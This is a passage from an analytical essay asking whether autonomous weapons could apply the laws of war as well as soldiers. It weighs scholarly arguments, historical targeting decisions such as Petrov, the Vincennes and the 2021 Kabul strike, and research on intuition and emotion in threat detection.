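The comparison is harder still because the things being compared often have no common unit. Heller borrows an example in which an attack would destroy a tank and kill its four soldiers, but would also destroy infrastructure that civilians depend on. No measurement can settle whether destroying a tank justifies a given amount of damage to a city's water supply.

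Winter has proposed using lives as the common unit, in a passage that Heller quotes and rejects. The attacker would compare the lives the attack would take with the lives its military success would save. Suppose an attack on an artillery battery would kill 4 civilians and save 10 of the attacker's own soldiers. If all lives count equally, the attack saves more lives than it takes. But soldiers accept risks that civilians don't, so perhaps a soldier's life should count for less. At half weight, the 10 soldiers count as 5, which is still more than 4, but at a third they count as about 3.3, which is less. The treaty doesn't specify a weight, nor does it define "excessive" as simply "greater". Most of the judgement lies in choosing the weight, and a machine can do the multiplication once somebody has chosen it.

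*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on the website of ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, points out that commanders also have little objective basis for deciding what is excessive. They have examples and legal precedents, which a programmer could put in a database. A machine that learned from the database might be as consistent as the commanders. But like any learning program, it would adopt the views of whoever made the decisions, including how much civilian lives should count.

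Heller accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality in some places, but he doubts that soldiers do any better, and he thinks some cases are easy. If the target is somebody like Osama bin Laden, he thinks only massive civilian harm would be excessive. If a tiny drone can kill one military leader with a few grams of explosive, the expected harm to civilians is zero, so there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage. The drone example assumes that the drone has found the right person, because a precise weapon that mistakes a civilian for a military leader will still kill the civilian.

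Proportionality is therefore the rule that best supports premise 3. It requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. Unlike the rule on surrender, it has no conventional signs that attackers can look for.

### Precautions

Article 57 of the Protocol, which Queguiner reviews in a paper on precautions in attack, requires "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

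Checking a target can simply mean recognising visible features, but deciding which checks are feasible takes practical judgement. An attacker may be able to wait an hour, send a second drone or attack at night when the street is empty, and each option has some military disadvantage. Heller argues that the duty of constant care could even oblige a state to use an autonomous weapon, if the weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would.

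The wording of Article 57 also affects who has to exercise the judgement. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) reports broad agreement among states that the law addresses people, so people and not machines must apply it. On this view a commander can't leave the proportionality judgement to the weapon, however sophisticated it is, and has to know enough about the weapon and the place to judge the attack before launching it. That is fairly easy if the weapon will fly for two minutes towards an isolated radar station, and much harder if it will spend six hours searching for targets over a town.

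A machine could still help with the duty to call off an attack. The ICRAC essay describes a hypothetical missile that turns away and destroys itself if it detects people near its target in the last second, too late for an operator to react. The missile would only need to detect people, not identify them. It would in effect be deciding whether to kill, but it is hard to see how anyone concerned about civilians could prefer the same missile without this ability.

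### Whether compliance always takes judgement

Schwarz and Renic think going through the rules like this misses the point. They argue that people designed the law for human agents, with human abilities and failings in mind, and that Heller separates its letter from its ethos. They also say he leaves out the "experiential and situated knowledge" that matters in war. Unlike machines, soldiers who fire at a suspected enemy position know what it means to kill a person, even if they don't know whom they will hit.

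Bo objects more specifically that complying with the rules on distinction and proportionality takes "contextual and evaluative judgements" as well as classification, so it is a mistake to treat an algorithm's output as equivalent to a person's judgement. She also doubts that the comparison Heller wants is possible, because human decisions have no clear benchmarks and armies mostly plan to use people and machines together.

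Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complaining that his critics "never explain precisely why IHL [international humanitarian law] compliance always requires human judgment". He takes up Bo's own example, in which an attacker mistakes a pickup truck for a tank. Avoiding this error only requires knowing what trucks and tanks look like. Heller says the law consists largely of two-way distinctions, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, and that people can usually tell from visible behaviour which applies. He thinks soldiers can follow the law only because it is this simple, since people are bad at reading one another's minds.

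Heller has the stronger argument here, because premise 3 is false as a claim about every lawful decision to kill. Schwarz and Renic show that soldiers understand killing in a way machines don't, but they don't show that a soldier needs this understanding to tell a tank from a truck. They might say it matters for compassion, which Heller treats as a separate issue.

But Bo's argument doesn't require that targeting decisions always take judgement. If a weapon will probably meet some cases that do, an army has to worry about those cases even if most are easy. Heller claims only that the law's categories *generally* depend on what people can see, and he agrees that the exceptions matter. He says that machines may not match soldiers in dense cities for decades, and perhaps never will, but may soon do better in the air and at sea. He also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use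 the weapon. The two sides therefore disagree less about using these weapons in cities than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Other defenders of autonomous weapons also want to discuss particular uses. *Beyond the Ban*, an earlier article by Heller and Lena Trabucco, compares machines with soldiers instead of asking whether machines could ever obey the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the principle of distinction. On its account, the principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately. A weapon could comply and still sometimes hit a civilian by mistake, as soldiers do.

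### Knowing when a rule applies

Suchman's argument is harder for Heller to answer, because it applies even to simple rules. Like Dreyfus, she thinks no rule can fully specify when it applies, so military rules leave that judgement to the people who follow them. "Attack vehicles that carry this marking" is easy to follow until the enemy abandons the vehicles and refugees start using them. A machine that attacked the vehicles would still be following its instruction correctly, because the marking is still visible.

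Suchman draws on a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computerised defence against nuclear missiles. Engineers can test whether a program meets its specification, but it is much harder to test whether the specification will suit the conditions the program faces, especially when an enemy is trying to create conditions that nobody expected. Suchman thinks the only ways to find out are repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of real use, and she considers neither possible for complex, deadly weapons.

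Her conclusion, that no autonomous weapon could lawfully select human targets, goes further than this argument supports. The conclusion relies partly on the claim that designers must state unambiguously when a machine should act, which is no longer true of machines that learn from examples. She replied in a note that learning programs still depend on specified formats of data, but this is a less serious limitation now that models can take in ordinary text and video. Armies have also gained some experience of using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But a learning machine would still have the problem of the refugees in marked vehicles if its training examples showed only soldiers in such vehicles, so somebody has to notice that the situation has changed.

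Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, objects to how lawyers usually frame the issue. They take the rules as given, ask whether a machine could carry them out and, if it can't yet, wait for better engineering. Kalpouzos thinks this assumes that an algorithm could express the law. Drawing on Dreyfus, he argues that the law of war depends on judgement by people with bodies, emotions and a place in society, and that nobody can reduce that judgement to code. He also warns that "it is humans who are becoming the 'killer robots'", and doubts that keeping a human in the loop would solve the problem if that person increasingly relies on AI.

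Kalpouzos's argument is most convincing about proportionality. If an army replaced "excessive" with a fixed number of civilian deaths, an officer could apply the number without asking whether the deaths were justified. The argument is much less convincing about uniforms, which leave a soldier little to interpret. Kalpouzos is also partly recommending how lawyers ought to think about the law, and someone who wants fewer civilian deaths could reject that recommendation if a more mechanical approach saved lives.

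### A ship at sea and a crowded street

How much judgement an attack needs depends heavily on where it takes place. Shooting down missiles with a ship's automatic gun, much like the carrier defence in MacIntosh's example, needs very little, and Suchman explicitly sets aside defences against uninhabited devices. The ICRAC essay supports a treaty against autonomous weapons but says the treaty would have to exempt such guns, because missiles arrive too fast for people to make each decision. Hunting for fighters in a crowded street needs a great deal of judgement.

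| Rule | Gun defending a ship from missiles | Weapon hunting fighters in a crowded street |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Speed, height and course identify most targets | Fighters may dress like everybody else |
| Direct participation | Doesn't arise | Depends on what people are doing and for which side |
| Surrender | Doesn't arise | Anyone may give up or be too badly wounded to fight |
| Proportionality | Little to weigh if no civilian craft are near | Most shots put civilians at risk |
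| Precautions | The crew can check for airliners before switching the gun on | A check may be out of date within seconds |

The ship's decision is easy, but not because it is made at sea. If the gun fires at a crewed warship, the crew may surrender by lowering their flag, and survivors in the water are protected because they are shipwrecked. Few civilians are at risk underwater. Heller mentions the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s. After a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact, it seeks out any submarine within range.

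The street is also harder for a machine that relies on recognition alone. Suppose a program correctly flags 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If nine missiles and one civilian helicopter are flying towards a ship, the program flags 8.55 missiles and 0.05 helicopters on average, so fewer than 1% of the objects it flags are civilian. Now suppose an equally accurate program scans a street with 10 fighters and 990 civilians. It flags 9.5 fighters and 49.5 civilians on average, so about 84% of the people it flags are civilians.

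A soldier who fired at everyone who looked like a fighter would kill as many civilians as an autonomous weapon that did the same with the same error rates. To do better, the soldier has to use further evidence, such as who is buying bread and who has been watching the patrol from a doorway.

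## When trained intuition can be trusted

A soldier who feels that a man in a doorway is watching the patrol on the enemy's behalf may be drawing on years of experience or just guessing, and the feeling can be equally strong either way. Premise 4 is that humans have sound implicit understanding and use it when they decide. The best evidence comes from skilled people who recognise something before they can explain it, and one of the best-known military examples dates from the Gulf War.

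### The blip on HMS Gloucester

Early on 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the American battleship Missouri. One soon fell into the sea. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw the other on his radar as a blip that looked just like an American aircraft returning to its carrier. He judged that it was a missile, and the Gloucester shot it down.

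According to Steve Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, Riley explained his decision by saying that the blip was moving faster than an aircraft, though people often say he couldn't explain it. But when experts replayed the radar tapes, they found that nobody could have worked out the blip's speed in the time he had.

Further analysis showed that the missile had first become visible on radar farther out to sea than returning aircraft usually did. Near a coast, radar also picks up echoes from the land, called clutter, and the missile took longer to emerge from them because it was flying lower than the aircraft. This made it seem to have come from the coast unusually fast. Riley had watched so many returning jets that he noticed the difference, although he was wrong about what it was. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experts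 make decisions, treats the case as an example of somebody taking an anomaly seriously when most people would explain it away.

This is good evidence that trained intuition exists, but it doesn't support premise 1. Once analysts had found the cue, a programmer could write a rule to flag anything that first appears unusually far from the coast.

Riley may also have had help. The official despatch in The Gazette credits the ship's Operations Room team with identifying the missile in less than a minute, without singling out one officer. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* adds that the crew of an American A-6 aircraft saw the launches and reported two plumes. If that report reached the Gloucester in time, the team had a reason to expect a missile before the blip appeared.

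### Petrov's reasons

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is probably the most famous person to have overruled a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He told his commander it was a false alarm. He was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch.

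Petrov told *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", according to an article in the National Security Archive. But he also had reasons. His main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have been a barrage and not five missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. (This was weaker evidence than it sounds, since the radar could detect missiles only well after launch and would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack.)

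Anybody can state these reasons, and a programmer could have written a rule that five missiles without radar confirmation don't count as an attack. Nobody had, so it was very useful to have a person there who could think of it with a siren going. That is a real advantage of human judgement, but it is closer to reasoning than to trained intuition, since Petrov couldn't have practised on real nuclear attacks.

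Petrov wasn't confident either. In an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Calling it a false alarm made sense even at 50/50 odds. If he was wrong, the radar would reveal the missiles minutes later, whereas wrongly reporting an attack might start a war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, says in the same article that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar anyway. If so, less depended on Petrov than people usually suppose.

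### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing normally on its way to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains how the mistake developed. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and wrongly matched it to the airliner. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. But in the last 20 to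 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another crew member told him that the aircraft was losing altitude. The ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing the whole time, from 900 feet to more than 12,000.

The investigators thought this crew member might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit a story he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They also suggested he might have made a simpler mistake and read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, as its altitude. They thought Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the altitude report mattered less than that, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Rogers also had less than four minutes to decide.

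The crew's memories are as worrying as their decision. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get it out of his mind. The investigators traced a colleague's memory of the same figure to after the missiles had hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

Samuel Cox's history for the US Navy, *The Fog of War* (2018), gives another explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, but the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet that really was descending, over the Gulf of Oman. The 1988 investigators had concluded that track numbers were not mixed up on the ships' data link, but their timeline records a British ship using 4474 for a distant friendly aircraft about three minutes before Rogers fired. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, also explores this possibility. If Cox is right,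 the crew's answer was accurate but described a different aircraft, and the computer system deserves some of the blame.

Cox also describes David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides, who correctly judged the same aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off none of a fighter's electronic emissions. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its much better radar, had a clearer picture.

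### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker named Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. Analysts had watched the white Toyota Corolla he was driving for about eight hours before a missile destroyed it, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the strike.

General Kenneth McKenzie of U.S. Central Command (2021) described the background at a press briefing. A bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Intelligence reports repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla as part of the next attack, and one arrived at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. The analysts were probably right, because somebody fired rockets at the airport from the compound the next day.

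Once the analysts suspected the car, they read ordinary behaviour as threatening. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the handover of a computer bag struck them because the airport attack had involved one. They also judged a package to be explosives partly because of its "careful handling", according to files quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but CBS News reports that nobody noticed.

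An example with invented figures shows how much confirmation bias can inflate an estimate. Suppose that one in a hundred cars visiting such a compound carries a bomb, and that each of four suspicious signs is three times as likely if the car carries one. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, from 1:99 to 81:99, or a 45% chance. But suppose three of the signs look suspicious only because the analysts already suspect the car, and are just as common among aid workers as among bombers. Then the odds rise only to 3:99, or about 3%. Watching for eight more hours could add another dozen signs like those three without adding any evidence of a bomb.

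The inspector general who led the investigation warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that it raises broader questions about how the United States chooses targets. At least one other strike also relied on weak signs. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, cites declassified files on a 2017 strike in the campaign against Islamic State, in which the attackers chose a vehicle because of its speed. Officials reviewing the footage soon identified the two dead as children.

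### Two conditions for skill

Klein spent much of his career admiring experts' intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing that people's intuitions are often wrong. When Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, compared their views, they expected to disagree about a lot and found that they mostly didn't. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

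- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning cues that are reliably related to what is going on or what will happen next.
- The person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Experienced firefighters meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public cue that reliably predicted it. A cue can be valid without guaranteeing success. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, where good moves improve the odds but can still lose.

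On this account, intuition is just recognition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers checked the cues with nurses at another hospital, then used them to train beginners. Kahneman and Klein think it must be possible in principle to specify the cues behind any genuine skill, which counts against premise 1 as far as skill is concerned.

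Confidence is a poor guide to whether somebody has met the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew how each one would perform, even after the results showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become especially overconfident when their evidence is flimsy but all points the same way, as it did in Kabul.

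Riley meets the conditions fairly well. Clutter hides low-flying objects in a regular way, and he had seen plenty of returning jets. He presumably had little experience with real Silkworms, but he only had to notice that this blip didn't fit the familiar pattern. The crew of the Vincennes also had valid cues, including a correct altitude reading, but apparently not enough practice. The investigators recommended exercises in which some incoming target drones would fly like airliners.

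### What drone crews can learn from their strikes

The tasks in drone targeting differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions. A crew finds out within seconds whether a missile hit the car, so its members can become very good at aiming, but finding out whether it was the right car is much harder. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of research on professions, which found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A drone crew has to do both jobs, because it must recognise that a man is loading jugs into a car and then work out why.

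If the attacker has no troops nearby, much of the feedback about a strike comes from the same cameras that helped choose the target. After the Kabul strike, McKenzie said it was very difficult to reach people on the ground. The video was also misleading. In a briefing that CNN (2021) broadcast the next day, the Pentagon cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of what the car had been carrying, but investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

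Some of the feedback was quick and accurate. Common Dreams, relaying a *New York Times* report, says that analysts raised the possibility of civilian deaths within minutes and had counted at least three dead children within three hours. But no one could tell from the deaths whether the car had held a bomb. Central Command took 19 days to announce that the car probably hadn't, and by then *The New York Times* had published its own long investigation, which is more attention than most strikes get.

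Suppose a crew carries out 100 strikes, hits the wrong people in 20 of them, and later learns of only 5 of those mistakes. It may believe that it is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. It will count the other 15 mistakes as successes and learn to trust the cues that misled it. Kahneman and Klein call environments that teach people the wrong lessons "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them and made his predictions come true.

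Crews learn even less from the strikes they decide against. If they let a car go and nothing happens, the driver may have been innocent or may have changed his mind. If they destroy a car and no attack follows, they may take credit for preventing one. McKenzie himself said of attacks that never took place that it is "very difficult to prove the negative".

Armies could train crews better by using recordings with verified answers, much as Polanyi's radiology students learned from X-rays with known answers. But those recordings would be just as useful for training a machine. Machine learning needs more or less the same conditions as human intuition, namely regular cues and many examples with reliable answers, so the tasks on which a crew's intuition deserves the most trust are often ones that a machine could learn. Heller argues that armies can expose machines to many more situations in training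 than soldiers, because soldiers have to eat and sleep, but the extra training helps only if the answers are right.

A defender of the human factor can fairly reply that people need fewer examples than machines and bring a lifetime of other experience to a new situation. A drone operator may never have seen a street before but has seen many people load cars. How far that experience applies in an unfamiliar city is a separate question.

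### Judgement against statistical rules

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted such things as students' grades or whether patients would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 later comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's account, the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

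Another study that Kahneman and Klein describe is more awkward for anyone who relies on implicit understanding. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician:

prediction = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 11 × score 11)

He chose the weights to match that clinician's own past judgements, not the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired, or who has just seen a memorable patient, may judge the same scores differently from one day to the next, while the formula always gives the same answer. Any unstated insight the clinicians had beyond the formula improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

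None of this shows that a formula would judge better than a soldier. Goldberg's clinicians were given 11 numbers, whereas a soldier sees a street, which somebody or something must turn into numbers before a formula can use it. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula also needs a reliable measure of the right answer, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A war may provide none of these, particularly if the enemy learns which behaviour the formula classifies as innocent.

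Formulas also tend to predict better than people when cues are weak, because they use weak cues consistently, but their predictions are still often wrong. If neither a person nor a program can reliably tell from the air whether a man is loading water or explosives, neither should fire on that evidence, even if one is slightly more accurate.

### How often soldiers misidentify people

It would help to know how often soldiers attack the wrong people, but a reliable rate is difficult to obtain. Heller points to misidentification statistics from Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that people are bad at telling targets apart. Bo objects that statistics on human error in targeting are lacking. Heller accepts that the concern is legitimate, because psychologists "are not permitted to kill their test subjects" and so no experiment can fully reproduce combat. But he thinks laboratory studies still indicate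 how likely soldiers are to make mistakes.

Records of known mistakes don't provide an error rate by themselves. Suppose an army discovers that its soldiers mistakenly attacked 10 civilians in a year. If they attacked 100 people in total, 10% of their attacks were mistakes. But if they also looked at 9,900 other civilians and correctly left them alone, they misidentified only about 0.1% of the civilians they saw. Both figures are correct, so a critic of the soldiers could cite the first and a defender the second. An army has little reason to record everybody its soldiers rightly ignored, and it won't discover all the mistakes either.

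Heller also mentions extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Accuracy matters for civilians' safety, since a bullet that misses a fighter may hit somebody else, but these statistics don't measure how well soldiers judge whom to shoot.

### Why famous hunches mislead

Riley and Petrov are famous because they were right when a great deal was at stake. Klein's work on insight, which Connors describes, has a similar limitation. Klein analysed more than 120 cases in which insight played a crucial role, which is a good way to learn how insight happens but can't show how often a hunch is correct.

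Suppose officers have 1,000 strong hunches and 300 are right. If one in ten of the correct hunches becomes a well-known story, but only one in a hundred of the mistaken ones does, people will hear about 30 successes and 7 failures. They will conclude that hunches are right 81% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

The Vincennes and Kabul cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for the number of civilians who died. Nobody writes a book about an airliner that a radar operator identified correctly. If Riley's blip had been an American jet, people would remember the same feeling about the same kind of evidence as the cause of a friendly-fire accident.

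## Empathy, mercy and fear in decisions to kill

Riley's hunch was about a blip on a radar screen, and he didn't need to care about anybody to have it. But people who believe in the human factor also have empathy in mind, so premise 4 has to be true of feelings as well as hunches. Its defenders make three different claims about what feelings do:

- Feeling reveals facts. A soldier who feels for a woman running towards him may realise that she is frightened and not hostile.
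- Feeling reveals moral weight. A soldier may know that a shot will kill somebody but have to feel something to grasp how bad that is.
- Feeling restrains. A soldier may let an enemy live because he can't bring himself to shoot, although the law would allow it.

A machine might do without some of these feelings. It could perhaps detect fear in a face without being afraid, and a rule could make it hold its fire even if it felt no mercy. It is harder to say what could replace a sense of how bad a death is.

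### Anger and guns that aren't there

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a mother chasing her children, who have toy guns. In this example, feeling reveals a fact, but other feelings can make people see things that aren't there.

Baumann and DeSteno (2010), in *Emotion guided threat detection*, tested this in five experiments. Police1's *Anger sets the stage for seeing threats where none exist* describes the basic version in detail. Students spent seven minutes writing about their daily routine, something that had made them happy, or something that had made them angry. They then watched street scenes on a computer. Now and then a person appeared for three-quarters of a second, holding a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet, and the students pressed a key to say which. Each student saw 40 of these images, half with guns.

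Students in a neutral mood mistook guns for harmless objects more often than the reverse, and happy students made both mistakes about equally often. Angry students were more likely to mistake a harmless object for a gun than the reverse, and did so significantly more often than the other groups. Sadness and disgust didn't have the same effect.

Angry people seem to show this bias because they expect guns. The bias disappeared when the experimenters led angry students to expect few guns, and calm students became biased when led to expect many.

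It's easy to see why expectations matter. Let *p* be the share of people somebody expects to be armed, and let *L* be how many times better an image fits a gun than a wallet. To be right as often as possible, that person should answer "gun" whenever

*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 0.5, the threshold is 1, so the image has to look more like a gun than a wallet. If *p* is 0.8, the threshold is only 0.25. The person will answer "gun" even when the image fits a wallet three times better, because 1/3 is more than 0.25. Anger doesn't appear in the formula. A machine will make the same mistake if its designers overestimate how many people in a street are armed, and a calm analyst may make it too after a briefing about a bomber in a white Corolla.

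The participants were students at computers who were moderately angry about something in their past. They only had to identify an object, not decide whether to shoot. Bill Lewinski, who studies police shootings, argues in the Police1 article that officers who shoot unarmed people by mistake usually seem intensely worried or afraid rather than angry. He has interviewed more than 1,000 officers who survived shootings, but an officer under investigation has good reasons not to mention anger.

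The effect also seems to depend on circumstances. Baumann, now publishing as Wormwood, ran a similar test with other colleagues after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. *Understanding emotion in context* (Wormwood, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) found that anger distorted students' perception of threats in the days after the attack, but not one or five months later. Each group had only 20 to 32 people, so the difference may be partly chance. If the difference is real, anger may distort soldiers' perception in the same way, since war is more like the days after a bombing than an ordinary term.

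Fear may work differently. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011) had 249 students imagine being ambushed by enemies, having a friend's attacker at their mercy, or visiting a foreign market. The students then had to identify a letter, E for enemy or F for friend, that flashed over a face for at most a twentieth of a second. Those who had imagined the ambush were the most accurate, and those who had imagined revenge were the least. Both scenarios made the students more inclined to label Arab men as enemies, even though the researchers had told them that ethnicity was irrelevant.

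None of these experiments tested empathy, so they don't show whether a soldier who feels for a frightened woman is better at reading her. This matters a great deal because misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq by one estimate Heller (2023) cites, and half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan by another. Heller argues that compassion cannot prevent mistaken killings. That is true if compassion means mercy, because a soldier who thinks he is shooting a fighter doesn't know there is a civilian to spare. But if empathy helps soldiers see who is a fighter, it would prevent these mistakes. The same estimates suggest that whatever empathy the attackers had was often not enough to do so.

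### The enemy in the bath

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected soldiers' accounts of enemies they didn't want to shoot, though all were lawful targets. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but to him this man was obviously a fellow creature.

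Orwell's feeling seems to have shown him something true and important. But the man would have been just as much a fellow creature if he had been properly dressed, and Orwell had no such reaction to the properly dressed men he had come to shoot. If feeling reveals the moral weight of a death, it does so inconsistently. Graves's feeling also did not save the German.

Schwarz and Renic object that machines don't understand what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is. They could fairly argue that a person who sometimes grasps what killing means is better than a machine that never does, for much the same reason that a sociopathic soldier makes people uneasy. However, people tend to feel more for one person they can see than for many they can't, so feeling is a poor guide to whether an attack that kills 40 civilians is much worse than one that kills 4. Feeling may be more useful for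 deciding how much a civilian's life should count, and people can do that before an attack.

### How often soldiers hold their fire

Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child who points a gun at a soldier. Shooting the child may be lawful, but a soldier might think of his own children and try to capture the child or go another way. A robot would lack this check on killing. Human Rights Watch also quotes the writer Armin Krishnan, who claims that the inhibition against killing is so strong that "most people would rather die than kill somebody".

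Heller replies that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to, so the mere possibility of mercy is a weak argument against autonomous weapons. Both claims look exaggerated. Heller's figure comes from statistics on soldiers in Vietnam who shot at the enemy, which isn't the same as killing. A soldier who fires back in an ambush might also spare an enemy he finds bathing the next morning. The figure is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's claim, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers show mercy.

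Heller adds that compassion is irrelevant to someone dropping bombs from 25,000 feet, and barely relevant to a drone operator who sees people as "moving smudges on a video screen". The evidence on drone operators is mixed. Human Rights Watch reports that some compare strikes to a video game, while *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) mentions numerous accounts of how intimate and distressing the work is.

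Mercy can also lead soldiers to disobey. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons would be perfect for a dictator, because even hardened troops may eventually refuse to fire on their own people. Heller answers that engineers could program the weapons not to attack anything they identify as civilian. In a design by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, the laws of war would be stored in a part of the memory that could be changed only with special permission from two people, each with a key.

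This might well stop a vengeful lieutenant, but it is much less useful against a government that controls both keys. Heller points out that soldiers also carry out criminal orders, probably far more often than they refuse them. Still, a dictator can't remove an army's reluctance with a software update, so that reluctance is one of the better arguments for keeping humans involved.

### Arkin's machine and the troops in Iraq

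Arkin mainly argues that soldiers' feelings cause many of the crimes that critics hope feelings will prevent. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) opposes this view but quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre's summary of it: the machines "wouldn't seek revenge. They wouldn't get angry or scared." *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that a machine that doesn't fear for itself can also wait whenever it is unsure, not only when it suspects a false surrender.

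The point about fear supports remotely piloted drones almost as much as autonomous weapons, since an operator on another continent isn't in danger either. But that operator can still be furious about an attack on people thousands of miles away, so the point about anger doesn't support drones to the same extent.

Supporters of Arkin often cite a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and it was the first in its series to ask about ethics on the battlefield, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The questions covered how troops had treated noncombatants and whether they would report a comrade for mistreating one. Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*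 gives the main results:

- About 10% admitted that they had abused noncombatants or damaged their property. That would be roughly 177 people.
- Fewer than half would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian.
- Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a noncombatant.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed, and praised the troops for not acting on such thoughts by mistreating anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people or their property.

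The survey is good evidence that many soldiers don't treat civilians with much sympathy, especially since people probably under-report their own misconduct. It is weaker evidence about killing, because the 10% includes people who only damaged property, and kicking civilians or breaking their belongings usually happens on patrols and house searches, which an armed drone wouldn't carry out. The link with mental health doesn't show that distress caused the violence, because the soldiers who saw the worst fighting may have been both more distressed and more violent.

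### Killing without passion

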